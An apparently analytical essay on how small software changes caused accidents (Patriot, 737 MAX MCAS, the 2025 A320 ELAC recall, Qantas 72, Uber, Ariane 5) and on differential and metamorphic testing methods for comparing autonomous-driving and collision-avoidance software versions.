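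The Army knew about the problem before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a target when the shift reaches 50%. The error grows in proportion to time, so the limit is 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate this limit. They assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long.

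The project office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers had found the fault and written a fix, but nobody had worked out how long the system could run before the fault became dangerous. A policy that accepts any difference once someone can explain it would not have prevented this failure.

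Comparing the partly updated software with its predecessor could have exposed the fault, but only at a high clock reading. If testers had started both versions afresh and run them for an hour, they would have found a shift of only about seven metres. They could have found the dangerous shift by setting the clock forward to 100 hours. But they would first have had to treat running time as part of the scenario, and the Patriot's designers had expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place.

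Correct timing would have let the battery track the Scud and fire at it, but this might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with new engines. It has a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the controls feel like those of earlier 737s at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

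Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading wrongly activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, the initial design could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees in ten seconds, while the released software could move it 2.5 degrees in the same time. The initial design also relied on several sensors, including accelerometers that measured the load on the aircraft, so that a single bad reading would not activate it. The released version could activate based on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

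Boeing made the increase when it gave MCAS a new purpose. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot progressively tightens a turn, and then modified it to act at low speeds too. The review's chairman described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication was part of the reason its unintended consequences were not addressed.

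The danger of the change depended on airspeed as well as on how many degrees the stabiliser moved. The force on a stabiliser grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at half the speed it must move about four times as far to produce the same force. An engineer could reasonably regard 2.5 degrees at low speed as comparable to 0.6 degrees at high speed. But the stabiliser stays where MCAS put it, and if the aircraft then speeds up, the same 2.5 degrees pushes the nose down much harder.

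Boeing's safety assessment rated MCAS failures as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to an article in Safety Systems (2021), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Boeing based this rating on a limit of 0.6 degrees at high speed and on an assumption that pilots would readily recognise the failure. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design of MCAS changed. Even a Boeing analysis that used the updated 2.5-degree limit rated an unintended activation as "major" in the normal range of flight, though "hazardous" in a wider range.

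The limit applied only to a single activation. If a pilot moved the stabiliser back with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later, and this could repeat for as long as the sensor reading stayed high. A pilot who undid only part of each movement would leave the stabiliser further nose-down each time. Boeing's redesign after the crashes allows only one activation for each high angle-of-attack event.

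The assessment also depended on how quickly pilots would act. Based on FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a pilot would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls. JATR found that the crews in the two accidents had not responded this way. In *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect a pilot's response. The false reading that activates MCAS can also set off other warnings, so the crew has to work out why the stabiliser is moving while those warnings are active.

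Comparing the early and released designs of MCAS in a simulator could have revealed the danger, but only if someone had chosen to simulate a faulty sensor. With accurate sensor data, the comparison would have shown MCAS moving the stabiliser further at low speed, as its designers intended. With a false angle-of-attack reading in otherwise normal flight, the early design should have stayed inactive, because the accelerometers would not have registered a hard manoeuvre, while the released design would have pushed the nose down. This difference would have been obvious, but judging its consequences would have required pilots in the simulator, with all the accompanying alerts.

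Outside assessors were also poorly placed to ask for such a test. AVweb reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA or its own test pilots about the revisions. JATR found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work on it independently. The FAA board that evaluates pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS either, because Boeing's draft crew manual no longer mentioned it.

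### The Airbus A320 pitch-down, 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

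The suspected cause was the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation agency, says the event probably occurred while control was switching between the two computers. JetBlue's fault report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second computer as the cause.

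The aircraft had the newest ELAC software, version L104. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert Airbus sent to airlines on 28 November, reported that one type of ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104. No earlier software version for that hardware had the problem. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later described the problem as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

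Airbus told operators to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and EASA made this mandatory the same day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60% of the A320 family in service. Most needed only a software reload, but about 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

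EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved, so they no longer have to stay on L103+. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event.

#### What is known about the cause

The leading explanation is a *single event upset*, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. One flipped bit can change a number greatly, as when flipping the highest bit of an eight-bit number turns 5 into 133. The error is temporary because the chip still works and the software can write the correct value again.

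Airbus reached this explanation largely by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruling out every scenario except radiation, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC. The source of the radiation is less certain. Airbus (2025) spoke publicly of "intense solar radiation", but SIDC notes that no solar proton storm was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible.

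Neither Airbus nor EASA has explained in its public notices what made L104 more vulnerable than L103+. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as keeping three copies of critical data. He presents this as a guess. With three copies, software can detect that one has changed and restore it from the other two. Daniels used this method when he worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380.

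It is also unclear which company wrote the code. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the functionality came from software outside its responsibility, according to the computer scientist Peter Ladkin in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025). Ladkin and others were puzzled that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

#### Whether a comparison would have found it

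If Airbus had replayed ordinary flights through L103+ and L104, the outputs might have differed only where the developers intended. To find the susceptibility, testers would have had to corrupt data deliberately while the software ran, a technique called *fault injection*. Even then, they would have had a huge number of possible faults to test, because one megabyte of memory holds about eight million bits and the effect of flipping any of them can depend on exactly when it flips. If the event did occur during a switchover between computers, the dangerous moment may have been brief.

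Fault injection is also difficult to use for comparing two versions, because an update often moves data to different places in memory. The same physical fault may then corrupt the altitude in one version and a maintenance counter in the other. Testers would have to match faults by the data they affect, but a new function has no counterpart in the old version. After the JetBlue flight, investigators had a recording of the event to narrow the search.

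#### Acting before the cause was clear

The sudden movement injured 22 people, even though the aircraft lost only 100 feet, a small distance compared with the 1,000 feet that usually separates aircraft at cruising altitude. The stress on the aircraft's structure was a separate concern. EASA required L104 to be taken out of service before a full explanation was available, because it based its decision on the worst credible consequence rather than on the brief loss of altitude.

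Returning from L104 to L103+ disrupted schedules and removed a safety protection along with the fault. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* both report that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight. If L104 had prevented an accident, there would be no investigation of it to compare with the JetBlue one.

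### Accidents without a harmful update

In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean and injured more than 100 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, quoted in SIDC, found that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent brief false spikes in angle of attack. The flight-control software could reject a single spike, but two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made it respond as if the aircraft were about to stall.

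The time between spikes mattered because the filter ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds after detecting a spike and used the last good value instead. It then went back to the current reading. A second spike during those 1.2 seconds had no effect, and one that arrived well afterwards started a new waiting period. But if a spike was present just as the waiting period ended, the filter accepted it as real. A shift of a few tenths of a second could therefore determine whether the spikes were harmless or caused a dive.

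A comparison with an earlier version would have missed this fault if both versions used the same filter. A test based on a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how behaviour should change when the situation changes in a known way, could have found it. For example, moving a false spike slightly earlier or later should never make the aircraft pitch down. Testers could check that rule without knowing the correct elevator position for any flight. After the accident, Airbus redesigned how the software processed angle of attack.

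Timing also mattered in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

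About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber's developers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The car travelled roughly 19 metres during the delay, began its planned slowdown only 0.2 seconds before impact, and hit her at about 63 km/h. By a simple calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to between 25 and 30 km/h, though the car would still have hit her. Predicting her path correctly a second or two earlier would have allowed the car to stop.

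Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This compared two versions of the software, but on a scenario taken from the crash itself. The NTSB's explanation included the software's shortcomings, but it named the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

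The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because of code that engineers had reused unchanged from the Ariane 4. The code converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value no longer fitted. The navigation unit then sent an error message that the main computer treated as flight data. The rocket veered off course after about 36 seconds and destroyed itself.

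The web page *Disasters due to rounding error* lists the Ariane 5 failure beside the Patriot failure, but Ariane 5 failed because a number was too large to store, not because it was slightly inaccurate. The Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 copies of the code would have produced identical results from the same inputs, so engineers needed to compare the inputs that the two rockets would generate. The same applies when a driverless car moves to a new city with the same software.

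### Selection and hindsight

These cases came to attention because they ended badly, so investigators can use them to trace how a small difference led to harm, but not to estimate how often that happens. Suppose developers release 10,000 updates with small behavioural differences and 100 with large ones, and that small differences cause an accident once in 1,000 updates and large ones once in 20. The accident record would then contain ten accidents from small differences and five from large ones, even though an update with a large difference was 50 times as likely to cause an accident.

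Harmless cases are often impossible to count from public records. Daniels suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude, because the JetBlue event followed so soon after the release of L104. His A380 software recorded each corruption it repaired, but he does not know how often such corruptions have occurred in service. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the fault on the JetBlue flight was very rare or was a common one that happened at an unlucky moment.

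A powerful solar storm struck on 11 and 12 November 2025, between the JetBlue flight and the recall. SIDC cites an estimate that aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the storm's peak. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft with one megabyte of exposed memory each would have about 60 flipped bits an hour in total. Many A320s were presumably still flying with L104, since the order to remove it came more than two weeks later. Yet EASA's 2026 directive describes only one pitch-down event. This suggests that most flipped bits had no noticeable effect even in the vulnerable version, though it doesn't show that L104 was safe.

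The Qantas fault was rarer still. The ATSB knew of no other case in which it had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours. That record covers only spikes that caused a pitch-down, and spikes with slightly different spacing could have passed unnoticed.

Knowing the outcome also makes the decisive detail look more obvious than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events and asked them to judge how likely several outcomes had been. People who had been told what happened rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

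Hindsight bias can also affect how people read an accident report. Dividing 50% by a shift of 20% every eight hours now looks like an obvious step for the Patriot office. In February 1991, it was one of many possible calculations for a team that modified the software six times during the conflict. The phrase "much more aggressive" describes MCAS as reviewers saw it after two crashes. During development, Boeing's engineers had other design changes to assess, most of which did not lead to an accident. The missing calculation and the outdated hazard assessment were both avoidable at the time, but hindsight makes it hard to judge how many other differences would have looked equally worrying.

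Investigators also have some choice about which difference to call decisive. At Dhahran, the Scud would have stayed inside the range gate if the software had used either time conversion consistently, operators had restarted the system that morning, the warning had named 20 hours as the limit, or the corrected software had arrived sooner. Investigators could attribute the accident to a small software difference (the missing subroutine calls) or to poor communication (the vague warning), and these descriptions can both be true.

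Early reports can get even the size of an event wrong. In the mailing-list discussion of the A320, Ladkin relayed a website's claim that the JetBlue aircraft had dropped 14,500 feet in five minutes, but cautioned that he did not know how reliable the site was. The NTSB put the drop during the pitch-down at about 100 feet. Official investigations correct many such errors, but they cover only events that someone noticed. To estimate how often small differences cause harm, researchers need to choose test scenarios before they know the outcomes and count the harmless results too.

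## Experiments that run two software versions on the same scenarios

Researchers who compare two software versions in a controlled experiment cannot run every scenario, so they have to choose which ones to test. They also have to decide which observed differences matter.

### Why a disagreement is not a verdict

Suppose the updated taxi passes a parked van with 0.9 metres to spare, where the reference version left 1.2 metres. A differential test would record a difference of 0.3 metres. It would record the same difference if the two distances were swapped, so the size of the difference is not enough to judge which version drove better. The narrower pass might be a regression, or it might correct a tendency to stray into the oncoming lane.

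Running more versions helps only a little. If four out of five versions agree, the fifth looks suspicious, but it may be the first to get the situation right, because successive versions share much of their code and training data and can share a mistake.

Testers therefore need a judgement from outside the comparison, such as a human driver's. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compared Tesla's Autopilot with a second steering network, using 420 hours of driving with Autopilot in control. The researchers used 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver chose or had to take back control, to check whether disagreements between the two systems indicated difficult situations. A disengagement suggests the driver was uncomfortable, but drivers can also take over for ordinary reasons or fail to take over when they should.

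The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* include a test report with a related comparison, between the driving model's output and the path a human driver took through a complicated arrangement of traffic cones. Such a comparison needs a recording of someone driving through the same situation, and the driver's path is only one of several acceptable paths.

### Metamorphic relations

Testers can also judge a difference without knowing the right behaviour in any single situation. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, a tester may not know the sine of a number x, but knows that it equals the sine of x + 2π. If a program gives clearly different answers for the two, at least one is wrong.

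The sine equation is a metamorphic relation, as is the earlier rule that shifting a false spike in time should never make an aircraft pitch down. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write the most common kind as

R(x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂)) := ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system under test, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input, which the tester makes by altering x₁. The input relation *ir* describes the alteration, and the output relation *or* describes its expected effect. The arrow means that if the input relation holds, the output relation should too.

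One driving relation is that a car should slow down when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. The source scenario might be a car approaching a junction in sunshine, and the follow-up is the same approach in rain. The tester does not need to know the correct speed in either scenario, only that the speed in the rain should be lower by at least a chosen amount.

To compare two versions, the tester runs each one through both scenarios, making four drives in total. If the reference version slows down for the rain and the updated version does not, the updated version has lost a desirable behaviour. The comparison therefore shows whether the update made the behaviour better or worse, not just that it changed.

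This judgement is only as reliable as the relation it is based on. A car that slows from 60 to 55 km/h for a pedestrian in its path satisfies a relation that requires a 5 km/h reduction, but may still hit the pedestrian. A violation can also be harmless, as when a car is already moving very slowly and doesn't need to slow further. Another relation in the set requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way if the obstacle becomes larger, although a careful driver would probably give a wider object more room.

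A violation of a relation confirms a safety-relevant problem only if the relation is sound in the situation where the tester applies it. Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that any violation confirms such a problem, but they acknowledge that an overly strict relation can cause false alarms, and they adjusted theirs after a pilot experiment.

### Searching for the largest difference

The same team, from the University of Ottawa and Huawei's Canadian research centre, combined differential testing and metamorphic relations in a tool called CoCoMagic. It searches for situations where an update changes how badly the system violates one of those relations.

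CoCoMagic is an evolutionary algorithm, which means it scores candidate solutions and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. It evolves two populations of candidates side by side. The first contains source scenarios, each with its own weather, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. The second contains *perturbations*, which are lists of changes to a scenario, such as adding a pedestrian and turning day into night. A test case pairs one scenario with one perturbation.

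Splitting the problem this way makes each search smaller and lets CoCoMagic try a promising perturbation on several scenarios without rediscovering it each time. Each scenario and each perturbation receives the highest score it has achieved in any scenario-perturbation pair. The algorithm keeps a small archive of each population, containing the best candidate and others chosen for variety, so that the search does not settle too early on near-identical cases.

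To score a test case, CoCoMagic first measures how far each version departs from the expected relation:

E(s, q, V) = D(V(s), V(q(s)))

V(s) is what version V does in scenario s, and q(s) is the same scenario after perturbation q. D measures the departure from the expected relation. A positive E means a violation, and a negative E means that the version complied with something to spare. CoCoMagic then compares the two versions:

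Diff(s, q) = | max(E of updated version, 0) − max(E of reference version, 0) |

The goal of the search is to maximise this number. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a case where the update improved the behaviour scores as highly as one where it worsened the behaviour by the same amount.

#### The InterFuser experiment

The team tested CoCoMagic on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system that combines camera images with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The reference version was the one InterFuser's developers released. For the updated version, the team collected more training data with InterFuser's own procedure and retrained the model on it. Both versions drove in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator.

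Five of the experiment's 11 relations required the car to slow down, for example when a pedestrian appeared ahead or night fell. The other six required the car's steering to stay the same, for example when its speed changed. The figures below are for the first five unless stated otherwise, and the team reports similar trends for the other six.

The team compared CoCoMagic with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which treats each scenario and its perturbation as a single unit. They ran each method ten times, with a limit of 500 simulations per run. Excluding differences below 0.25, the average difference in violation was 1.55 for the cases that CoCoMagic found, 1.01 for the genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search.

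CoCoMagic also found large differences sooner. With a moderate severity threshold and a requirement that cases differ moderately from each other, it found nearly twice as many cases as either alternative within the same budget. But when only cases very unlike each other counted, the genetic algorithm found more at the lower severity thresholds. A developer looking for many separate faults may therefore prefer a less aggressive search.

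These results show that CoCoMagic is good at finding large differences in how much two software versions violate a relation. They don't show how many of those differences would lead to a collision. The experiment also covers only one driving system and one simulator.

The choice of simulator can change a test's result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a road on which a simulated car left its lane in the BeamNG simulator but not in the Donkey simulator. If two versions behave differently in the same simulator, the simulator cannot be the only cause. But a regression that appears in CARLA might not appear in another simulator or on a real road.

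#### Alarms that disappeared on repetition

Simulation noise caused some of the differences. When a version's violation exceeded 0.2, the team ran the test case twice more and took the median of the three results. Across both groups of relations, CoCoMagic's first runs produced 412 differences above 0.2. After the repeat runs, 53 of these (12.9%) fell below the threshold or turned out to be invalid.

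Repetition therefore removed about one alarm in eight, but the procedure checks only for false alarms. The team did not repeat a case if neither version exceeded 0.2 on its first run, so a lucky first run could hide a real regression. The 12.9% figure does not measure how often that happened. Small regressions are the most likely to be missed, because a little noise can push them below the threshold.

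#### Rules that describe where the versions differ

Engineers cannot work out what an update has changed just by reading a list of several hundred test cases. The team therefore used RuleFit, a method that grows decision trees, turns the paths through them into if–then rules, and keeps a small set of rules that together predict the result. They applied it to 2,573 test cases from all the searches, including 606 in which the versions did not differ. For this analysis the team kept the direction of each difference, so a rule could show whether the update had helped or harmed.

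According to one rule, the retrained version tended to do worse when the car was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. According to another, it did better when the car was moving slowly in very dark conditions. Four of the five example rules the team lists for regressions involve a pedestrian or obstacle close to the car, where the safety margin is likely to be small.

Four industry experts each rated ten rules, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. The rules' predictions were off by 0.71 on average, only slightly more than the 0.67 and 0.68 for far more complicated models that used between one and two thousand decision paths.

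But none of these models could reliably distinguish a difference of 0.5 from no difference, because their typical error was larger than 0.5. Every case in which the versions differed matched at least one rule, but rules broad enough to also match cases in which the versions agreed could achieve the same coverage. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recommend using the rules as starting points for investigation, not as diagnoses.

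### Small differences the search discards

One of the team's examples shows the risk of concentrating on large differences. In the source scenario, the car crosses an empty junction in clear weather. The perturbation puts a pedestrian on the crossing ahead and adds rain. The original InterFuser stopped at a safe distance from the pedestrian, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close by, with a violation of 1.14.

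The team counted the cases each method found at six severity thresholds: 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3. The pedestrian case meets only the lowest. The team excluded anything below 1.0, citing its "limited discriminative value and minimal impact". If the violation had been 0.15 smaller, the case would not have counted, however close the car came to the pedestrian.

The score can fall without the danger falling because it measures how far the car's speed departed from the expected reduction and does not include the distance to the pedestrian. A car that brakes too little can receive the same score whether it passes half a metre or five metres from the pedestrian.

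#### Lost margin inside the safe region

CoCoMagic's formula replaces every negative E with zero, so it doesn't measure any difference between two versions that both comply. The table below illustrates this by applying the same formula to stopping distances. A negative margin is the extra distance the taxi would have needed to stop in time, and the formula uses that distance as the size of the violation.

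| Situation | Margin of reference version | Margin of updated version | Difference by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide avenue | 8 m | 6 m | 0 |
| Narrow street | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Street lined with parked vans | 1 m | −1 m | 1 |
| Both versions already fail | −1 m | −4 m | 3 |

The taxi loses two metres in each of the first three situations. The formula gives the narrow street the same score as the wide avenue, although the updated taxi has only half a metre left in the narrow street. It gives the street with parked vans a score of 1, although the update turned a safe stop into a collision there. It gives the highest score to a situation in which both versions fail. That is a serious regression, but developers could already have found the problem by testing the old version.

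The formula replaces negative values with zero because the search would otherwise reward cases in which both cars slow down sharply for a pedestrian and one slows down even more. Such differences can be large but harmless, and they could fill the results. Using zero discards all differences between compliant runs, including runs that leave almost no margin.

#### Averages and alignment

Averaging and tolerances can also hide a small or brief difference before the two versions are compared. For relations that require a car's speed to stay the same, Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest averaging the difference in speed over the whole run and subtracting a tolerance for minor variations. Suppose a car drives 6 metres per second too fast for one second of a 30-second run, and at the expected speed for the rest. The average difference is 0.2 metres per second, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the formula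 would treat the run as compliant.

They also mention aligning the two runs in time before comparing them, which allows for runs of unequal length. But a flexible alignment, like a loose conformance tolerance, could hide the taxi's later braking.

#### Realistic scenarios and smaller differences

The team also tried to make CoCoMagic produce more realistic cases. They collected about 800 situations from ordinary InterFuser drives in CARLA, then used them as starting points for the search in place of random ones and lowered the score of any test case that differed too much from them. "Realistic" here means similar to earlier simulated driving, not to driving on real roads.

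The most realistic version of the search, which used both measures, roughly halved the distance between the test cases and the recorded situations. It also reduced the average difference from 1.41 to 0.91, this time excluding only values below 0.1. That average is below the 1.0 that the team had required for a case to count, so a developer who applied that cut-off would lose many of the cases most similar to everyday driving.

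The team did not measure safety margins, so their results cannot separate a harmless difference of 0.6 from one that left a car centimetres from a pedestrian. The results therefore don't show that the smaller differences were dangerous, but they also provide no evidence that differences below 1.0 have minimal impact.

#### How far the reasons go

Yousefizadeh and colleagues give several practical reasons for concentrating on large differences. The most persuasive is that near-zero differences often come from randomness in the simulator. However, their own noise cut-offs were between 0.1 and 0.25, which leaves a wide range of differences, from 0.25 up to 1.0, that they considered too large to dismiss as noise but too small to count.

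Each test case also takes about two minutes to simulate, so a search cannot explore every kind of difference equally. This justifies directing the search towards some cases, but not discarding a result once the simulation has run. A developer could keep every reproducible difference and use the scores only to decide which to examine first.

The final reason is that engineers have limited time to review the results. The team limited RuleFit to 30 rules partly because people struggle to absorb more, and they let people decide whether to block a release. A short list is useful, but developers could rank it by remaining safety margin instead of by the size of the difference. Otherwise, reviewers may never see the cases where a small difference had the worst consequences.

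The team used the 1.0 cut-off to compare search methods. They did not propose it as a standard for releasing software, and the risk comes from using it as one.

### Filtering disagreements in recorded images

Developers can also compare versions without a simulator. Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, ran five versions of openpilot on three existing image datasets, hoping that the variety in such datasets would help testers reach rare situations sooner. The images are not labelled with a correct driving response, so their framework, DiffTest4AV, looks for disagreements between the versions.

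Most disagreements are unimportant, so DiffTest4AV filters them. It uses statistical analysis to identify differences that go beyond ordinary variation, because several responses to the same image may be acceptable. For example, if the five versions usually steer within half a degree of each other, a gap of that size does not mean much. The framework then rates the severity of each difference, which helps testers prioritise among a huge number of possible inputs.

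Finally, it checks whether the difference persists over a sequence of images. A driving system keeps producing new outputs, so it can often correct a momentary error before the car has moved far. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the driving model runs 20 times a second, so an error in a single output lasts about 50 milliseconds.

With these filters, Woodlief and colleagues detected severe, long-lasting failures in a commercially available system without labelling the images. This is useful evidence that ordinary road recordings can expose serious disagreements between versions, but much weaker evidence about small differences, which the framework is designed to remove.

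These filters are especially likely to remove two kinds of small difference. A slight sideways drift may last for minutes but look trivial at any one moment, so it could fail a test of severity. In the case of the taxi's later braking, the two versions would give very different braking commands, but only for a fifth of a second, or four outputs at openpilot's rate, so the difference could fail a test of duration. Whether the filters would remove either case depends on the thresholds the testers set.

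The argument for requiring persistence is strongest when later outputs can undo an earlier one, as in steering along a lane, and weaker when a brief error commits the car to an action, such as pulling out in front of an oncoming vehicle. A filter could therefore require less persistence near such decisions.

Running versions on recorded images is also open-loop testing, which limits what testers can conclude about consequences. *OVPD* (2026), which introduces a dataset for testing driving systems, notes that existing open-loop tests correlate only weakly with safety risks in closed-loop driving. A disagreement in DiffTest4AV is therefore a good reason to run a closed-loop test, but testers can't reliably predict the result from the size of the disagreement.

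### Comparing outcomes in the air and at sea

Aviation researchers had earlier judged differences by their outcomes. In 2018, Ritchie Lee and colleagues compared TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners already carried, with a prototype of its successor, ACAS X. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The team looked for encounters in which TCAS would prevent a near collision but ACAS X would not.

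Their method, *differential adaptive stress testing*, simulates the same encounter with each system. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, chooses the disturbances in the encounter, such as the other aircraft's manoeuvres. It receives a higher reward when the outcomes differ in the desired direction. The method builds on an earlier one for finding the most likely path to a failure, so it also favours plausible sequences of events.

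This approach looks specifically for cases in which the new system is worse, whereas CoCoMagic's search maximises differences in behaviour and so also rewards improvements. It can also give full weight to a small difference that changes the outcome, such as an instruction to climb that comes a second too late. However, it is not designed to report encounters in which ACAS X merely leaves less room than TCAS did. Lee's team compared two separate designs but also proposed the method for regression testing.

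A study of navigation software for uncrewed boats took a different approach, and looked for regressions in simulation results that developers had already collected. The two versions did not need to have run the same scenarios. The researchers trained one statistical model to predict the old version's score in any scenario, and another to predict the new version's score. They then used each model to fill in the results that the corresponding version was missing:

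predicted change = predicted score of new version − measured score of old version

For scenarios that only the new version had run, they subtracted the old version's predicted score from the new version's measured one.

The models, called quantile random forests, also give a range for each prediction. Suppose the old version scored 0.80 in an encounter with another boat, and the model predicts that the new version would score between 0.65 and 0.78. The whole range is below 0.80, so the model predicts a regression with high confidence, though the regression may be as small as 0.02. If the range were 0.65 to 0.85, the new version might be better or worse. The researchers could rank cases by the lower end of the range to be cautious, or by the upper end to be confident that a regression was real.

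They then grouped the predicted regressions, first by severity and then by the conditions in which they occurred. A developer might learn, for example, that the new version was slightly worse whenever another boat approached quickly from the right. Grouping helps with small regressions because a loss that looks like noise in one scenario is more convincing when it appears in many similar ones.

The researchers checked the predictions on artificial functions whose true regressions they knew. Typically, only 1–2% of the predictions fell outside the ranges, compared with an expected rate of about 5%, so the ranges were somewhat cautious. The researchers then applied the method to software that had to avoid other vessels under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

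The main weakness for safety assessment is that a statistical model estimates a score from nearby scenarios. It may smooth over an abrupt change in a boat's behaviour if the change occurs within a narrow range of conditions where neither version has run many scenarios. The artificial test functions had gradual boundaries between regions of good and bad performance, so they did not test this problem severely.

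### Searching near the safety boundary

A search for dangerous small differences could start from the safety margin. By the margin theorem, a small difference can cause a failure only in scenarios where the reference version's margin is also small. One possible score is the share of the margin that an update removes:

share lost = (reference margin − updated margin) ÷ reference margin

In the stopping-distance table, the taxi loses two metres of margin in all three situations. That is 25% of its margin on the wide avenue, 80% on the narrow street and 200% on the street with parked vans. A loss above 100% means that the update has turned a pass into a failure. The score therefore ranks them sensibly.

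When the reference margin is only a centimetre, ordinary variation between runs could make the formula produce a very high score. Testers could guard against this by never dividing by less than the typical variation, and by repeating the highest-scoring cases with both versions. They would also need a separate measure, such as impact speed, for scenarios in which the reference version already fails.

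Researchers have already developed searches that concentrate on boundaries. Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe a method by Goss and Akbaş that first explores a wide range of driving scenarios, then refines the search around those that cause failures. The researchers who studied uncrewed boats had previously built a search for conditions where a small change causes a large change in performance.

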